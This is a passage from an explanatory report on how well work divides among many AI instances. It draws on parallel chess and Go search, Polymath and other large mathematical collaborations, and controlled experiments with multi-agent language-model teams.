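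The developers later measured how many more positions a team of threads has to examine to play as well as one thread. In short games, 64 threads needed about twice as many, an efficiency of around 50%. Efficiency rose as the games got longer, as the calculation for Young Brothers Wait suggests. The developers extrapolated from this trend that more than 300 threads could reach 80% or higher in the long games of computer championships. They called this a leap of faith, since the longest of these games involve about 2,000 times as many positions as any they tested. The extrapolation also assumes that the hardware can keep all the threads running at full speed.

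Lazy SMP may not be better for every program. *Lazy SMP and "lazy cluster" experiments*, a forum discussion, reports that Stockfish and a rival, Houdini, became much stronger on 16 or more cores when they switched from Young Brothers Wait to Lazy SMP. But one programmer in the discussion found that Young Brothers Wait still worked best in his own program. These are forum reports, not controlled tests, and the programs may have changed in other ways at the same time.

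### Monte Carlo tree search

Alpha-beta worked poorly in Go, partly because it was hard to write a formula that scores a Go position. *Monte Carlo tree search* does not need one. *Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Chaslot, Winands and van den Herik, 2008) divides the method into four steps, which the program repeats until its time runs out. The program follows promising moves down the tree built so far, adds a new position at the end, plays a largely random game from there, and uses the outcome to update the average result of every move on the path.

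In the first step, a common rule is to pick the move with the highest value of

average result + C√(ln N / n)

where n is the number of times the program has tried the move, N is the number of times it has visited the position, and C is a constant. The second term gives a bonus to moves that it has hardly tried. Suppose that one move has won 60 of 100 trials and another has won two of four. With C = 0.35, the first move scores 0.68 and the second 0.88, so the program tries the second.

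This is a bandit problem, and parallel workers face the difficulty of batched trials. If 16 workers choose at once, they all calculate the same scores and pick the same move. *Virtual loss* prevents this by counting each unfinished game as a loss until its result arrives. In the example, the first worker's unfinished game lowers the second move's score from 0.88 to 0.74, and the next worker's lowers it to 0.64, so the third worker picks the first move.

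Chaslot and colleagues compared ways of sharing the search among threads in their Go program, Mango, on a 13×13 board with one second per move. They measured how much extra time a single thread would need to play as well as 16 threads.

| Method | What the 16 threads do | Gain in strength, as a multiple of time |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf | Play random games from the same new position | 2.4 |
| Tree | Build one shared tree | 3.3 |
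| Tree with virtual loss | Build one shared tree but spread out | 8.5 |
| Root | Build separate trees and add up the results | 14.9 |

The separate trees did best, although the threads exchanged nothing until the end. With four threads, they played as well as a single thread given 6.5 times as long. Chaslot and colleagues suspected that a single search in Mango tended to spend too long on one promising line, and that several separate searches were less likely to make the same mistake. On a smaller board with four threads, the separate trees and the shared tree did about equally well. The separate trees' advantage may therefore have come partly from a weakness in Mango's search. Early separate work similarly helped the simulated firms that settled on a design too soon.

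With virtual loss, another Go program, Fuego, scaled almost perfectly to at least 64 threads on an idealised machine with shared memory, but without it scaling stopped at eight. The speedup depended heavily on how much time the players had. Beyond a certain point, more search also stopped improving Fuego's play, so thousands of threads would have been little use at tournament speeds even with perfect scaling.

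At the 2009 Computer Olympiad, the Go program Zen ran on one four-core machine. It beat Fuego, which ran on ten eight-core machines, and Mogo, which ran on twenty 32-core machines and so had 160 times as many cores as Zen. This shows that a better program can make up for a very large difference in hardware. Mogo's loss is partly explained by the slower sharing of results between separate machines, but because Zen was also a different program, the result doesn't show how much strength Mogo lost by spreading its search over a cluster.

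Newer methods are designed to make clusters more effective. ICLR Blogposts' *Understanding Methods for Scalable MCTS* describes one from 2011 that gives each position a home machine. A worker that needs to update a position sends a request to that position's home machine and continues without waiting for a reply. Positions near the start of the tree get far more requests than the rest, so their machines can become overloaded. A later version reduces the overload by reporting results back up the tree less often.

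Another method, WU-UCT, counts unfinished games without treating them as losses. Treating them as losses, as virtual loss does, can steer workers away from a good move. On 15 Atari games, WU-UCT's speed rose almost in proportion to the number of workers, with little drop in quality, but virtual loss did better in some other tasks, such as designing molecules.

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *On Effective Parallelization of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, analysed what is lost when workers have to choose before earlier results arrive. M workers can finish a fixed number of simulated games almost M times as fast as one, but they choose those games with less information. For trees two moves deep, they prove that the total loss from examining inferior moves over n simulated games is of the order of

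ln n + M/√(ln n)

A single worker loses about ln n, so the second term is the extra loss from working in parallel. It shrinks towards zero very slowly as the search gets longer. Going from a million simulated games to a trillion reduces it by only about 29%.

### How much is the extra search worth?

A perfect speedup can still bring only a modest improvement in play. If each further move of depth multiplies the search by b, the *effective branching factor*, then N times as much search adds

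log N / log b

moves of depth. For a program without pruning, b is the number of moves in a position, about 36 in chess. Belle, a chess machine from around 1980, had to do five to six times as much work for each further move, according to Marsland and Campbell. Stockfish 17 needed about 357 million positions to reach a depth of 49 from the starting position, which makes its average b about 1.5.

| Times as much search | Extra moves, b = 36 | Extra moves, b = 5.5 | Extra moves, b = 1.5 |
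|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 17 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.9 | 8.1 | 34 |

The last column should be read with some caution, because Stockfish reaches its depth by examining most lines only briefly. But the depth gained by adding workers depends greatly on the search method. A million workers without pruning gain fewer moves of depth than a thousand with Belle's pruning.

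Playing strength tends to follow a similar pattern. In Chaslot and colleagues' tests, Mango gained about 57 rating points each time its thinking time doubled, up to 16 seconds per move. According to ICLR Blogposts, Google DeepMind's MuZero also gains a roughly constant amount per doubling. If that pattern held indefinitely, a million times as much search would add only about 20 times as much playing strength as the first doubling.

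The gains per doubling often shrink too. *Monte Carlo Go Has a Way to Go* used up to 128 processors to test programs that judged each Go move by random games alone. In each match, one side played four times as many random games as the other before choosing a move. This advantage mattered less as both sides played more random games, and with the improved versions of the program, the side with the advantage eventually won only about 55% of the time. One reason is that quadrupling a random sample only halves its error.

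Diminishing returns took much longer to find in chess. Ken Thompson found none in 1982 when he played versions of the chess program Belle against versions that looked ahead one move less. Yoshimoto and colleagues credit Heinz with demonstrating them in 2001, using many more games and a stronger program. More recently, Stockfish's developers found that a 20% difference in time was worth 38 rating points to Stockfish 7 but only about 25 to Stockfish 15. Extra search seems to add less as programs get better at using the search they already have.

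Improving the program can help more than adding workers. In games of about ten seconds a side, Stockfish 14 needed roughly six times as long as Stockfish 17 to play on equal terms. In one-minute games, it was still weaker with eight times as long. It would need more than eight threads to make up that difference, because multiplying the number of threads helps less than multiplying the time by the same factor.

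### From board games to real opponents

A chess program can list every legal move, has the full board position and can test a sequence of moves without playing it. Someone planning a trade war or a military campaign has none of these advantages, and each one affects how well the work can be divided.

Without fixed rules, the planners first have to think of the options. Many instances could do that in parallel, but copies of one model may overlook the same option, and if an opponent uses it, the analysis of the listed replies becomes much less useful. A program can sometimes learn the rules instead. MuZero searches with a model of the game it learned from experience, and ICLR Blogposts reports that more search improves its play with this model too. But MuZero could learn from an enormous number of games of Go, and a government can't repeat a war thousands of times to learn from it.

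Hidden information makes the branches less independent. In poker, the value of betting a strong hand depends on how often the player makes the same bet with a weak one, so two workers can't solve the two cases separately. In chess, a position's value doesn't depend on how the players would have acted elsewhere in the tree. Search can still help in games with hidden information, and programs for bridge, Scrabble and poker have long used random sampling to deal with cards or tiles they can't see.

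A fast simulator may be the hardest advantage to replace. Mango played 3,400 random games per second on a single core. If an AI instance takes an hour to simulate a campaign, a million instances running for an hour would complete about as many simulations as Mango did in five minutes on one core. If the simulator is also inaccurate, a larger search will find more plans that succeed only because of the simulator's errors, just as faulty code passes weak tests.

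Some lessons from game search should still apply. If one instance finds a reply that defeats a plan, a thousand others can stop working out the plan's details, so it makes sense to test the most promising plan briefly before assigning many instances to the alternatives, as in Young Brothers Wait. A shared record of findings can also replace much of the work of assigning tasks, as it does in Lazy SMP. These methods don't require a computer, and human analysts divided up lines of play when Garry Kasparov played chess against "the World" in 1999.

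In a real contest, the planners still have to wait to see what the opponent does, but spare instances could use that time to prepare replies.

The benefit of a search advantage also depends on the contest. In noughts and crosses, it does not help against an opponent who already plays perfectly. In the Stockfish matches, the program running on eight threads lost only three games in 1,000 to the same program on one thread, but more than half of the games were draws.

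## What do large human collaborations show?

The fullest records of many people thinking about one research problem come from mathematics, where several groups have worked in public and in writing. Some groups tried to solve a single problem together, and another divided millions of small problems among its members.

### Polymath1

In January 2009, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a hard problem by posting comments. Scientific American's *Project Polymath* (2010) quotes him as wanting a problem that "does not naturally split up into a vast number of subtasks".

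He chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns noughts and crosses in many dimensions. Suppose each square on an n-dimensional board has a label of n digits, each of them 1, 2 or 3. Three squares form a line if replacing every x in a pattern with 1, then 2, then 3 gives their labels. The pattern 1x3x, for example, gives 1131, 1232 and 1333. A player can fill six of the nine squares on the ordinary board without completing such a line, and at most 450 of the 729 squares (62%) on the six-dimensional board. The theorem implies that the largest share a player can fill without completing a line falls towards zero as the number of dimensions grows.

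Mathematicians had known since 1991 that the theorem was true, but the proof used advanced tools from another field. Gowers asked for a more elementary proof of a special case, or an explanation of why his approach was unlikely to work.

Barany (2010), in *[B]ut this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions*, describes Polymath1's rules, which grew from twelve to fifteen. One was a request not to go away and do calculations on paper, because Gowers wanted everyone's thinking to be visible. The participants did not intend the work to divide into separate tasks, and in Thompson's terms the project was an experiment in mutual adjustment. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) attributes the results of such projects to the rapid exchange of informal ideas.

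The discussion opened on 1 February. According to *Introduction to the Polymath Project and "Density Hales-Jewett and Moser Numbers"*, six people posted 24 comments in the first day, among them a high-school teacher and a graduate student. Within six weeks Gowers announced success, and the group had proved the whole theorem instead of only the special case. The proof took about seven months to write up and appeared as a paper in October. The write-up took that long partly because the argument was scattered across hundreds of comments, although the participants were probably also working less intensively by then.

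Counts of participants vary because they measure different things. Totals of over a hundred include everyone who left any comment. Gowers and the physicist Michael Nielsen, in an article in *Nature* later that year, counted only mathematical comments and found about 800, by 27 people. Two other counts, of 39 contributors and of 23 people with notable contributions, seem to use looser and stricter definitions of a contribution. Scientific American reports that just six people, all professional mathematicians, did most of the work.

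Gowers thought the group helped mainly by abandoning bad ideas sooner. A mathematician can spend months on an approach that another expert would immediately recognise as hopeless. This benefit depends on the experts knowing different things, so a group of identical copies might benefit much less.

### More people, more posts

Participation was similarly concentrated in later projects. *A collaborative path to scientific discovery* (Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues, 2021) examines five Polymath projects with 57 to 199 participants each. In four of them, the most active 10% of participants wrote about 80% of the posts.

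Posts per day grew roughly as the number of participants to the power 1.46, so twice as many participants went with about 2.75 times as many posts. For Polymath1 alone, the exponent was 1.30. Gargiulo and colleagues interpret this as collective intelligence, in which people produce more when others join in. But an exciting development could both attract more people and make each of them write more. The study also counted posts, not mathematical results. If everyone read everything, doubling the number of participants would multiply each person's reading by about 2.75 and the group's total reading by about 5.5.

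Harder problems seem to concentrate the work further. *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems* (Kloumann, Tan and colleagues, 2016) compared the Polymath research projects with "mini-polymaths", which used the same format for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A few people dominated the discussion much more in the research projects than in the mini-polymaths. One explanation is that fewer people could contribute to open research. Another is that the research projects lasted much longer, which gave the keenest participants more time to out-contribute the rest.

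Kloumann and colleagues also tested whether outsiders could pick out the comments that participants had marked as highlights. The task was difficult. The best algorithms did better than chance, and graduate students in applied mathematics did about as well as the algorithms. A large team of AI instances would have the same problem if each had to decide which of thousands of messages deserved its attention.

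Occasional participants sometimes influenced the discussion. Gargiulo and colleagues looked for posts that differed from earlier discussion but resembled what came after. In three of the projects, the most active members wrote more of these posts than expected, but in Polymath5, the least active members did. The measure relies on shared mathematical terms, so it can't distinguish good ideas from mistakes that others repeated.

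Polymath8 shows how a group can improve an argument and still need someone else to find a better one. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014) describes the group's effort to understand and improve his work. Each part of Zhang's argument produced a number that the next part used, so people could improve the parts separately and pass on better numbers. By the summer they had reduced the bound to 4,680. That November James Maynard, who was not working with the group, proved a bound of 600 by a different method, which Terence Tao, a leading member of Polymath8, had also found independently. The group then adopted the new method and reduced the bound to 246.

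### Twenty-two million small questions

In September 2024 Tao, one of the six most active people in Polymath1, launched a project that was much easier to divide. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than fifty contributors worked out which simple algebraic laws imply which others.

The laws concern an operation, written ◇, that combines any two elements of a set into one element of the same set. One of the laws is x ◇ y = y ◇ x, which means order does not matter. There are 4,694 different laws that use the operation at most four times. For each ordered pair of different laws, the project asked whether every operation that obeys the first also obeys the second, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

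Some implications between laws are easy to settle. If x = x ◇ y for every x and y, then setting y to x gives x = x ◇ x, so the first law implies the second. The converse fails when ◇ picks the larger of two numbers, because x ◇ x is always x, but 0 ◇ 1 is 1, not 0.

The questions were easy to divide among contributors because nobody had to wait for one answer before working on another. A contributor could apply one technique to a few laws without knowing the rest of the project. But some answers followed from others. If law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, so only 10,657 of the roughly 8.2 million true implications needed a direct proof.

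Programs did most of the routine work. *Automated theorem provers*, which search for proofs by applying logical rules, found enough proofs to establish all the true implications. To find counterexamples, contributors had a computer try every operation on sets of up to four elements, about 4.3 billion in all. Just 524 of them disproved 13.6 million implications, about 98% of the false ones. The search took 165 hours of processor time, which a thousand processors could have completed in about ten minutes. Much of the speed therefore came from methods that settled thousands of questions at once, and only some from having fifty people.

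Strangers could contribute without having to be trusted because they submitted their proofs in Lean, a programming language with a small core program that checks every logical step. In an ordinary collaboration of fewer than ten mathematicians, the members check each other's work. That would have been impractical with millions of mathematical claims from people who mostly didn't know each other. Bolan and colleagues report that many informal proofs contained serious errors. Other software made sure that only one person could claim a task at a time.

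Lean can check a proof, but not whether the statement being proved is the one the author meant. Maintainers therefore had to review definitions, statements and code, and some of them needed a broad understanding of the project. Bolan and colleagues say that having too few maintainers at the start led to design mistakes that were hard to reverse.

### The last 362 questions

The easiest questions took a small part of the project's time. The dates below come from Bolan and colleagues and from *Equational Theories Project*, a presentation by two participants, Weber and Tsyrklevich (2025).

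| Date | Days since launch | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2024 | 9 | Lean proofs of all true implications complete |
| 16 October 2024 | 21 | 362 questions still open |
| 21 November 2024 | 57 | Informal answers to all questions |
| 14 April 2025 | 201 | Lean proofs of all answers complete |

More than 99.998% of the questions had answers within three weeks. Answering the last 362 took another five weeks, and completing the Lean proofs took almost five more months.

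Simple methods had left about a thousand questions unanswered, many of which needed a counterexample with infinitely many elements. In one such case, contributors learned to build the operation one entry at a time, choosing each entry so that the law still held. They then automated this method and used it to settle hundreds of other questions. Programs could do this work in parallel, but only after someone had found the method.

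About two dozen questions needed their own constructions. The hardest took several months to solve and formalise, and its Lean proof has more than 4,000 lines. Several people wrote parts of that proof, so even this work could be divided to some extent. But once the other questions were done, a single difficult one could determine when the project finished.

The group also studied the same questions for finite sets only. By December 2025 it had answered all but two of them, which are mirror images of each other, so settling one would settle the other. The language models available during the main project were of little help with the hard cases, although AI systems have since become much better at mathematics.

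### Kasparov versus the World

Voting is another way to combine many people's judgement. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played a game on a Microsoft website against anyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. His opponents had a day to choose each move and played the one with the most votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said that he had never put as much effort into another game.

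Voting alone probably doesn't explain why the World played so well. Four young analysts recommended moves, and one, Irina Krush, organised much of the research with strong players and members of a public forum. She kept a tree of the analysed continuations so newcomers could see what others had examined. The voters followed her recommendations for most of the game. At move 58, her recommendation reached the website too late, and the voters chose a weaker move.

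A vote does not combine the reasons behind people's choices. If one player sees that a move loses a pawn and another sees that the pawn doesn't matter, neither learns what the other saw by voting separately. They could learn it from the shared tree. It is also easy to join a chess game late, because a newcomer needs to know only the current position and a few facts about earlier moves, but someone who joins a mathematical proof midway may have to understand everything before it.

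Discussing moves openly put the World at a disadvantage, because Kasparov could see some of its plans by reading its forum, as he later acknowledged doing. A developer's AI instances could share their analysis privately, but the analysis might become harder to keep secret as more instances and computers had access to it.

### Several routes to the same goal

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, worked on several ways of producing *fissile material* in parallel because its leaders did not know which would succeed. Fissile material is a substance whose atoms can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Three methods would separate the rare isotope uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, using centrifuges, porous barriers or electromagnets. The other two would make plutonium in a reactor that used either graphite or heavy water. In the spring of 1942 the project's scientific leaders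 recommended pursuing all five.

If each of the five methods had an independent 40% chance of success, pursuing all of them at once would give a 92% chance that at least one worked. This shows why a government at war might pay for several methods even if it thought each would probably fail.

The leaders dropped the centrifuge later in 1942 and built plants to enrich uranium with electromagnets and with porous barriers, as well as graphite reactors to make plutonium. In 1944 they added a plant that enriched uranium using temperature differences. None of the uranium plants worked well enough alone, so in 1945 engineers ran them in sequence, with each plant further enriching the output of the one before. Methods that had begun as alternatives became stages of one process. The reactors produced the plutonium for the Trinity test and the Nagasaki bomb.

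Scientists at Los Alamos first planned a plutonium bomb that would fire one piece of plutonium into another. In 1944 they found that plutonium from the reactors would start reacting too early for this design. A small group had already been studying a backup design that used explosives to compress the plutonium, so the laboratory could switch most of its effort to that.

These alternatives relied on different physics, so one could succeed where another failed. AI instances could likewise develop several designs at once, but building them could still be expensive. The electromagnetic and porous-barrier plants together cost about a billion dollars, roughly half of what the whole Manhattan Project cost.

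### Do large teams have fewer new ideas?

*Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. It found that small teams more often produced work that changed the direction of later research, while large teams more often developed existing ideas.

Their measure, the *disruption index*, uses citations. For a paper, it is

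D = (a − b)/(a + b + c)

where a is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, b is the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and c is the number that cite only its references. A score near 1 means that later researchers cite the paper in place of the work it built on. A score near −1 means that they usually cite it together with that work.

As teams grew from one to 50 people, papers fell by about 70 percentiles on this measure, software by about 50 and patents by about 30. Differences in topic and research design explained only a small part of the decline. Most of it appeared even when the same people moved between small and large teams.

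The measure can misrepresent important work. In 1995, Wolfgang Ketterle's group published a paper on creating a *Bose–Einstein condensate*, a state of matter predicted in the 1920s. The work earned Ketterle a share of a Nobel Prize, but the paper scored −0.58 because physicists who cited it often cited earlier research too.

Longer reference lists also lower the score. Suppose 100 later papers cite a paper, 60 of them cite none of its references, and another 100 papers cite only its references. Its score is (60 − 40)/200 = 0.1. If the paper had reported the same discovery but listed more references, perhaps only 40 of the 100 would have cited none of them. The score would then be (40 − 60)/200 = −0.1, even if the number of papers citing only its references stayed the same.

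After accounting for citation inflation, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, found that team size had a very small negative effect on disruption, and that the effect became positive for teams of eight or more. The original result is therefore weak evidence that adding people makes a team less original.

Even if the original result were right, it would apply to the size of each team, not the total number of researchers. A developer with a million AI instances could organise them into more than 300,000 teams of three, but would still need a way to find the best ideas among them.

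### From volunteers to copies

The organisers chose these mathematical projects partly because they expected collaboration to work. Tao looked for a problem with many loosely connected parts, answers that were easy to check and a clear measure of progress. Bolan and colleagues call the result a "maximally favorable environment" for collaborative research. *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, a post on Tao's blog, associates broad collaborations with problems that may be less deep than those mathematicians traditionally study. Gowers avoided a problem with obvious subtasks but still chose one that looked feasible. Gargiulo and colleagues report that only six of the 15 Polymath projects that followed Gowers's led to a peer-reviewed publication. An ordinary research problem would therefore probably divide less well than the successful projects suggest.

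On the other hand, volunteers had limits that AI instances would not. They had other jobs, and many could spare only a few hours. The mathematical comments in Polymath1 came to about 170,000 words, which would take a person roughly 12 hours to read once. An AI instance with a large enough context could read them in minutes, so new instances would have less trouble catching up. The time newcomers need to catch up is one cause of Brooks's law. Researchers may also keep a promising idea private to get credit for it, but copies would not have this motive because they have no careers to protect.

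How much this would help depends on why a few people did most of the work in the Polymath projects. If others stayed out because they lacked time or could not follow the discussion, many instances might contribute where volunteers could not. But the next step in a proof may require someone to understand the whole argument and notice a connection between distant parts. A thousand instances could each read the whole argument, but if they all noticed the same connection, they would make no more progress than one.

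Volunteers in the Equational Theories Project had an advantage over copies of a single AI model because they brought different knowledge. One who joined late introduced a useful theory that the first participants had not known. A modern AI model might already have learned that theory, since it was trained on more mathematics than any person has read. But if one copy failed to recognize that the theory was relevant, the others would probably miss it too.

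## What do controlled experiments with AI teams show?

Researchers can measure the benefit of a team by giving the same tasks to one AI agent and to several. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this with a single agent and four kinds of team, most of which had three workers:

- In an *independent* team, the agents work alone and a final step joins their answers together without comparing them.
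- In a *centralised* team, an additional agent, the orchestrator, assigns the work and checks the results.
- In a *decentralised* team, the agents debate until they agree.
- A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator, but its workers can also message each other.

The current version of the study covers six benchmarks. Kim and colleagues ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four of them and eight models on the other two, for a total of 260 configurations. The table compares the best and worst kinds of team with a single agent, averaged over the models.

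| Benchmark | One agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

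These are relative changes. The largest gain, 80.8%, means centralised teams answered 63.1% of the financial questions instead of 34.9%. The largest loss, 70.0%, means independent teams crafted 17.0% of the items instead of 56.8%. The average change across all benchmarks and kinds of team was −0.3%.

Records of the runs suggest why the results differ so much. For a financial question, one agent could read regulatory news, another could read company filings, and a third could study the effect on operations. To make a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the item. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting job was necessary.

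That explanation is plausible, but the six benchmarks differ in many other ways. Kim and colleagues point out that Finance Agent and PlanCraft have almost the same complexity score (0.41 and 0.42), so complexity alone can't explain the opposite results. However, they based those scores partly on how much teams had struggled on each benchmark, which makes the comparison weak evidence.

### Splitting a fixed budget

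Kim and colleagues aimed to give every system the same amount of computing, an average of 4,800 tokens of reasoning per task. They were therefore testing whether it is better to split a fixed budget among several agents or give it all to one. A developer with idle hardware faces a different choice, because they can give each added instance its own budget.

Suppose a task takes eight steps in order and the budget is 12 steps. One agent can finish with four steps to spare. Three agents sharing the budget equally get four steps each, so they can finish only by handing the work over, and each handover uses part of the budget. If each agent had 12 steps, any of them could do the whole task alone, so the team should succeed at least as often as one agent, provided it could recognise a correct result. It would not finish sooner, though. The losses on PlanCraft therefore don't show that extra instances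 must do harm when computing is plentiful.

Teams and single agents may not have had equal computing budgets in practice. The published settings allow a single agent ten steps per task and the three workers in a centralised team up to 45 in total. Single agents averaged about seven turns per task and hybrid teams about 44. If the teams did use more computing, that may explain some of their gain on financial questions, and a shortage of computing is less likely to explain their losses on PlanCraft.

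### Errors that spread

In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a Google Research post about the first version of the study, Kim and Liu (2026) write that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. According to the current version, these numbers estimate the extra computation caused by coordination failures. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times.

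The 17.2 figure is puzzling even as a measure of wasted computation, because the same study reports no coordination failures in independent teams, whose members never coordinate. The separate counts of mistakes are easier to interpret. Single agents left out a fact they needed in 16% to 25% of cases, independent teams in 24%, and centralised teams in 8%. This suggests that a checker catches some errors. However, hybrid teams, which have the most complicated arrangement, had coordination failures in 12% of cases, compared with 2% for centralised teams.

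### Do strong agents gain less from a team?

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents brings little or no benefit once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. This comes from a formula they fitted to their results, in which the main terms for extra agents are proportional to

0.040 − 0.236P

where P is one agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The expression is zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

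The exact threshold is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the second number (−0.236) is right, the break-even point could be anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding, but the second number, which implies that strong agents gain less, is not significant when they allow for having only six benchmarks (p = 0.105). The result that stays significant is that systems do better on tasks that single agents also do well on.

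Some better support for the threshold comes from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where it correctly separated gains from losses in 15 of 16 cases, although each case used only 20 tasks. Kim and colleagues also tried three newer models on web research, and all three did better with the best team than alone. GPT-5.2, the strongest alone, gained least, going from 45% of tasks solved to 48%. Gemini 3.0 Pro went from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%.

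The full formula predicts results only modestly well, explaining about 37% of the variation in results that were not used to fit it (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A simpler formula containing only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination add almost no predictive power. The first version of the study, with four benchmarks and 180 configurations, had an R² of 0.513. It also found a strong penalty for teams on tasks with many tools, but this penalty became much smaller when Kim and colleagues added the other two benchmarks.

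The formula reportedly picks the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases. For the three newer models, though, it picked the hybrid team every time, and another kind of team always did better.

### When the experimenters set the dependencies

Mieczkowski and colleagues varied the dependencies directly and measured time as well as success. They gave teams of one to five identical agents three programming projects: a mathematics library, an analysis of simulated data and a drawing program. Each project had 20 subtasks and came in three versions. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

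| Version | Dependencies among the 20 subtasks | Amdahl's limit, two agents | Amdahl's limit, five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 18 independent | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Mixed | A chain of ten, and ten independent | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Serial | 16 dependent on one another | 1.1 | 1.2 |

When the experimenters assigned the subtasks in advance, parallel projects gained the most, with a typical speedup of 2.19, and serial projects hardly gained at all, as expected. Even on parallel projects, teams were significantly slower than the limit allows, mainly because of the GPT and Gemini teams.

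Amdahl's law underestimates the possible speedup for the mixed version. One agent could work through the chain of ten while another did the ten independent subtasks, which would halve the time if all the subtasks took equally long. The law gives two agents a speedup of only 1.33 because it assumes that the second agent is idle during the serial part. A mixed team that only reaches Amdahl's limit may therefore still be wasting time.

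In a second experiment, the agents had to decide among themselves who would do what. The median speedup fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so a typical self-organising team took about 14% longer than one agent working alone. The median number of failed tests during the work rose from 4 to 19. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote files a teammate had written, and started subtasks before the ones they depended on were ready. They also spent more rounds exchanging messages without finishing anything, and larger teams sent more messages.

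Self-organising teams did have one advantage, because other agents could take over a slow agent's unfinished subtasks. In each round, the slowest agent typically finished 1.42 seconds after the average in a self-organising team and 2.64 seconds after it in a team with fixed assignments. The gap for fixed assignments was 3.91 seconds on mixed projects and 1.73 on parallel ones. A few seconds matter little on a project that takes days, but the delay could be much longer if one agent got stuck on a difficult subtask.

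Teams also increased computing use far more than speed. On serial projects with fixed assignments, they used an average of 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast. In self-organising teams, token use rose with team size but the speedup did not.

The comparison between 1.36 and 0.88 is somewhat unfair to the self-organising teams, because the experimenters knew all the dependencies and planned the work for the other teams, and the measured times don't include that planning. A real team would have to do its own planning, although a simple numbering rule would be enough for work like the aircraft maker's 5,000 manuals.

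### Do more copies add new information?

Another group of experiments had agents repeat the same work instead of dividing it. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) had teams of two to 16 agents answer the same questions and then vote or debate. They used three small models (Qwen, Llama and Mistral) on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, logic, common sense and medicine.

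Teams of identical agents stopped improving at about four members. More varied teams kept improving up to about eight members. Two agents with different models and instructions did slightly better than 16 identical ones (67.7% against 65.3% in the voting tests).

| Members of the team | Best accuracy by voting, any team size |
|---|---|
| Identical | 65.5% |
| Same model, different roles | 66.0% |
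| Different models, same instructions | 71.5% |
| Different models and roles | 76.9% |

The second row matters most for someone with many copies of one model. Telling one copy to be a mathematician and another a logician added only half a percentage point.

The benefit of mixing models may be smaller than it appears in the table. Yang and colleagues compare mixed teams with the average of three single-model teams, so a mixed team could do better partly because it includes the best of the three models. To rule this out, they would have to compare the mixed team with a team using only that model. Kim and colleagues, who combined strong and weak models on web research, found that centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, while decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher.

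Yang and colleagues also prove a limit on what any team can learn:

I(Z; Y | X) ≤ H(Y | X)

Here X is the question, Y is the right answer and Z is everything the agents write. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the question, and the left side is how much of that uncertainty the agents' writing removes. If four answers are equally likely, the uncertainty is two bits, so no team can remove more than that.

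This is true of every team, because nobody can remove more uncertainty than there is, so it doesn't show that teams of identical agents stop improving at four members or at any other number. It also applies poorly to mathematics, because an arithmetic question completely determines its answer. In strict information theory, the uncertainty is zero before any agent starts work, even though finding the answer may take hours of calculation.

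A second result concerns diminishing returns. Suppose each independent source of evidence has a chance α of supplying any piece of information that is still missing. After K sources, at most (1 − α)ᴷ of the uncertainty remains. With α = 0.5, four sources leave at most about 6%, and a fifth lowers that limit to about 3%. Identical agents gain less because several of them may amount to only one source. But Yang and colleagues assume in their proof that the sources are independent and equally useful, and they acknowledge that real agents may not be.

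One study estimated the number of sources in a team from how much the agents' written reasoning differed. On one science benchmark, identical agents who voted amounted to about 1.2 sources and were 81.3% accurate, while the most varied teams amounted to about 1.5 and were 87.5% accurate. But different wording doesn't always mean useful new evidence. When agents with different roles but the same model debated, the estimate rose and accuracy fell slightly.

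None of this limits teams of identical agents that divide a job instead of repeating it.

### Newer models and larger teams

In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested one, three, five and seven agents on Terminal-Bench without dividing a fixed budget among them. With GPT-5-mini, one agent solved 29.6% of the tasks, three solved 34.1%, five solved 34.8% and seven solved 31.5%. The seven-agent team used about four times as many output tokens as one agent. The weaker GPT-5-nano solved about 10% however many agents there were.

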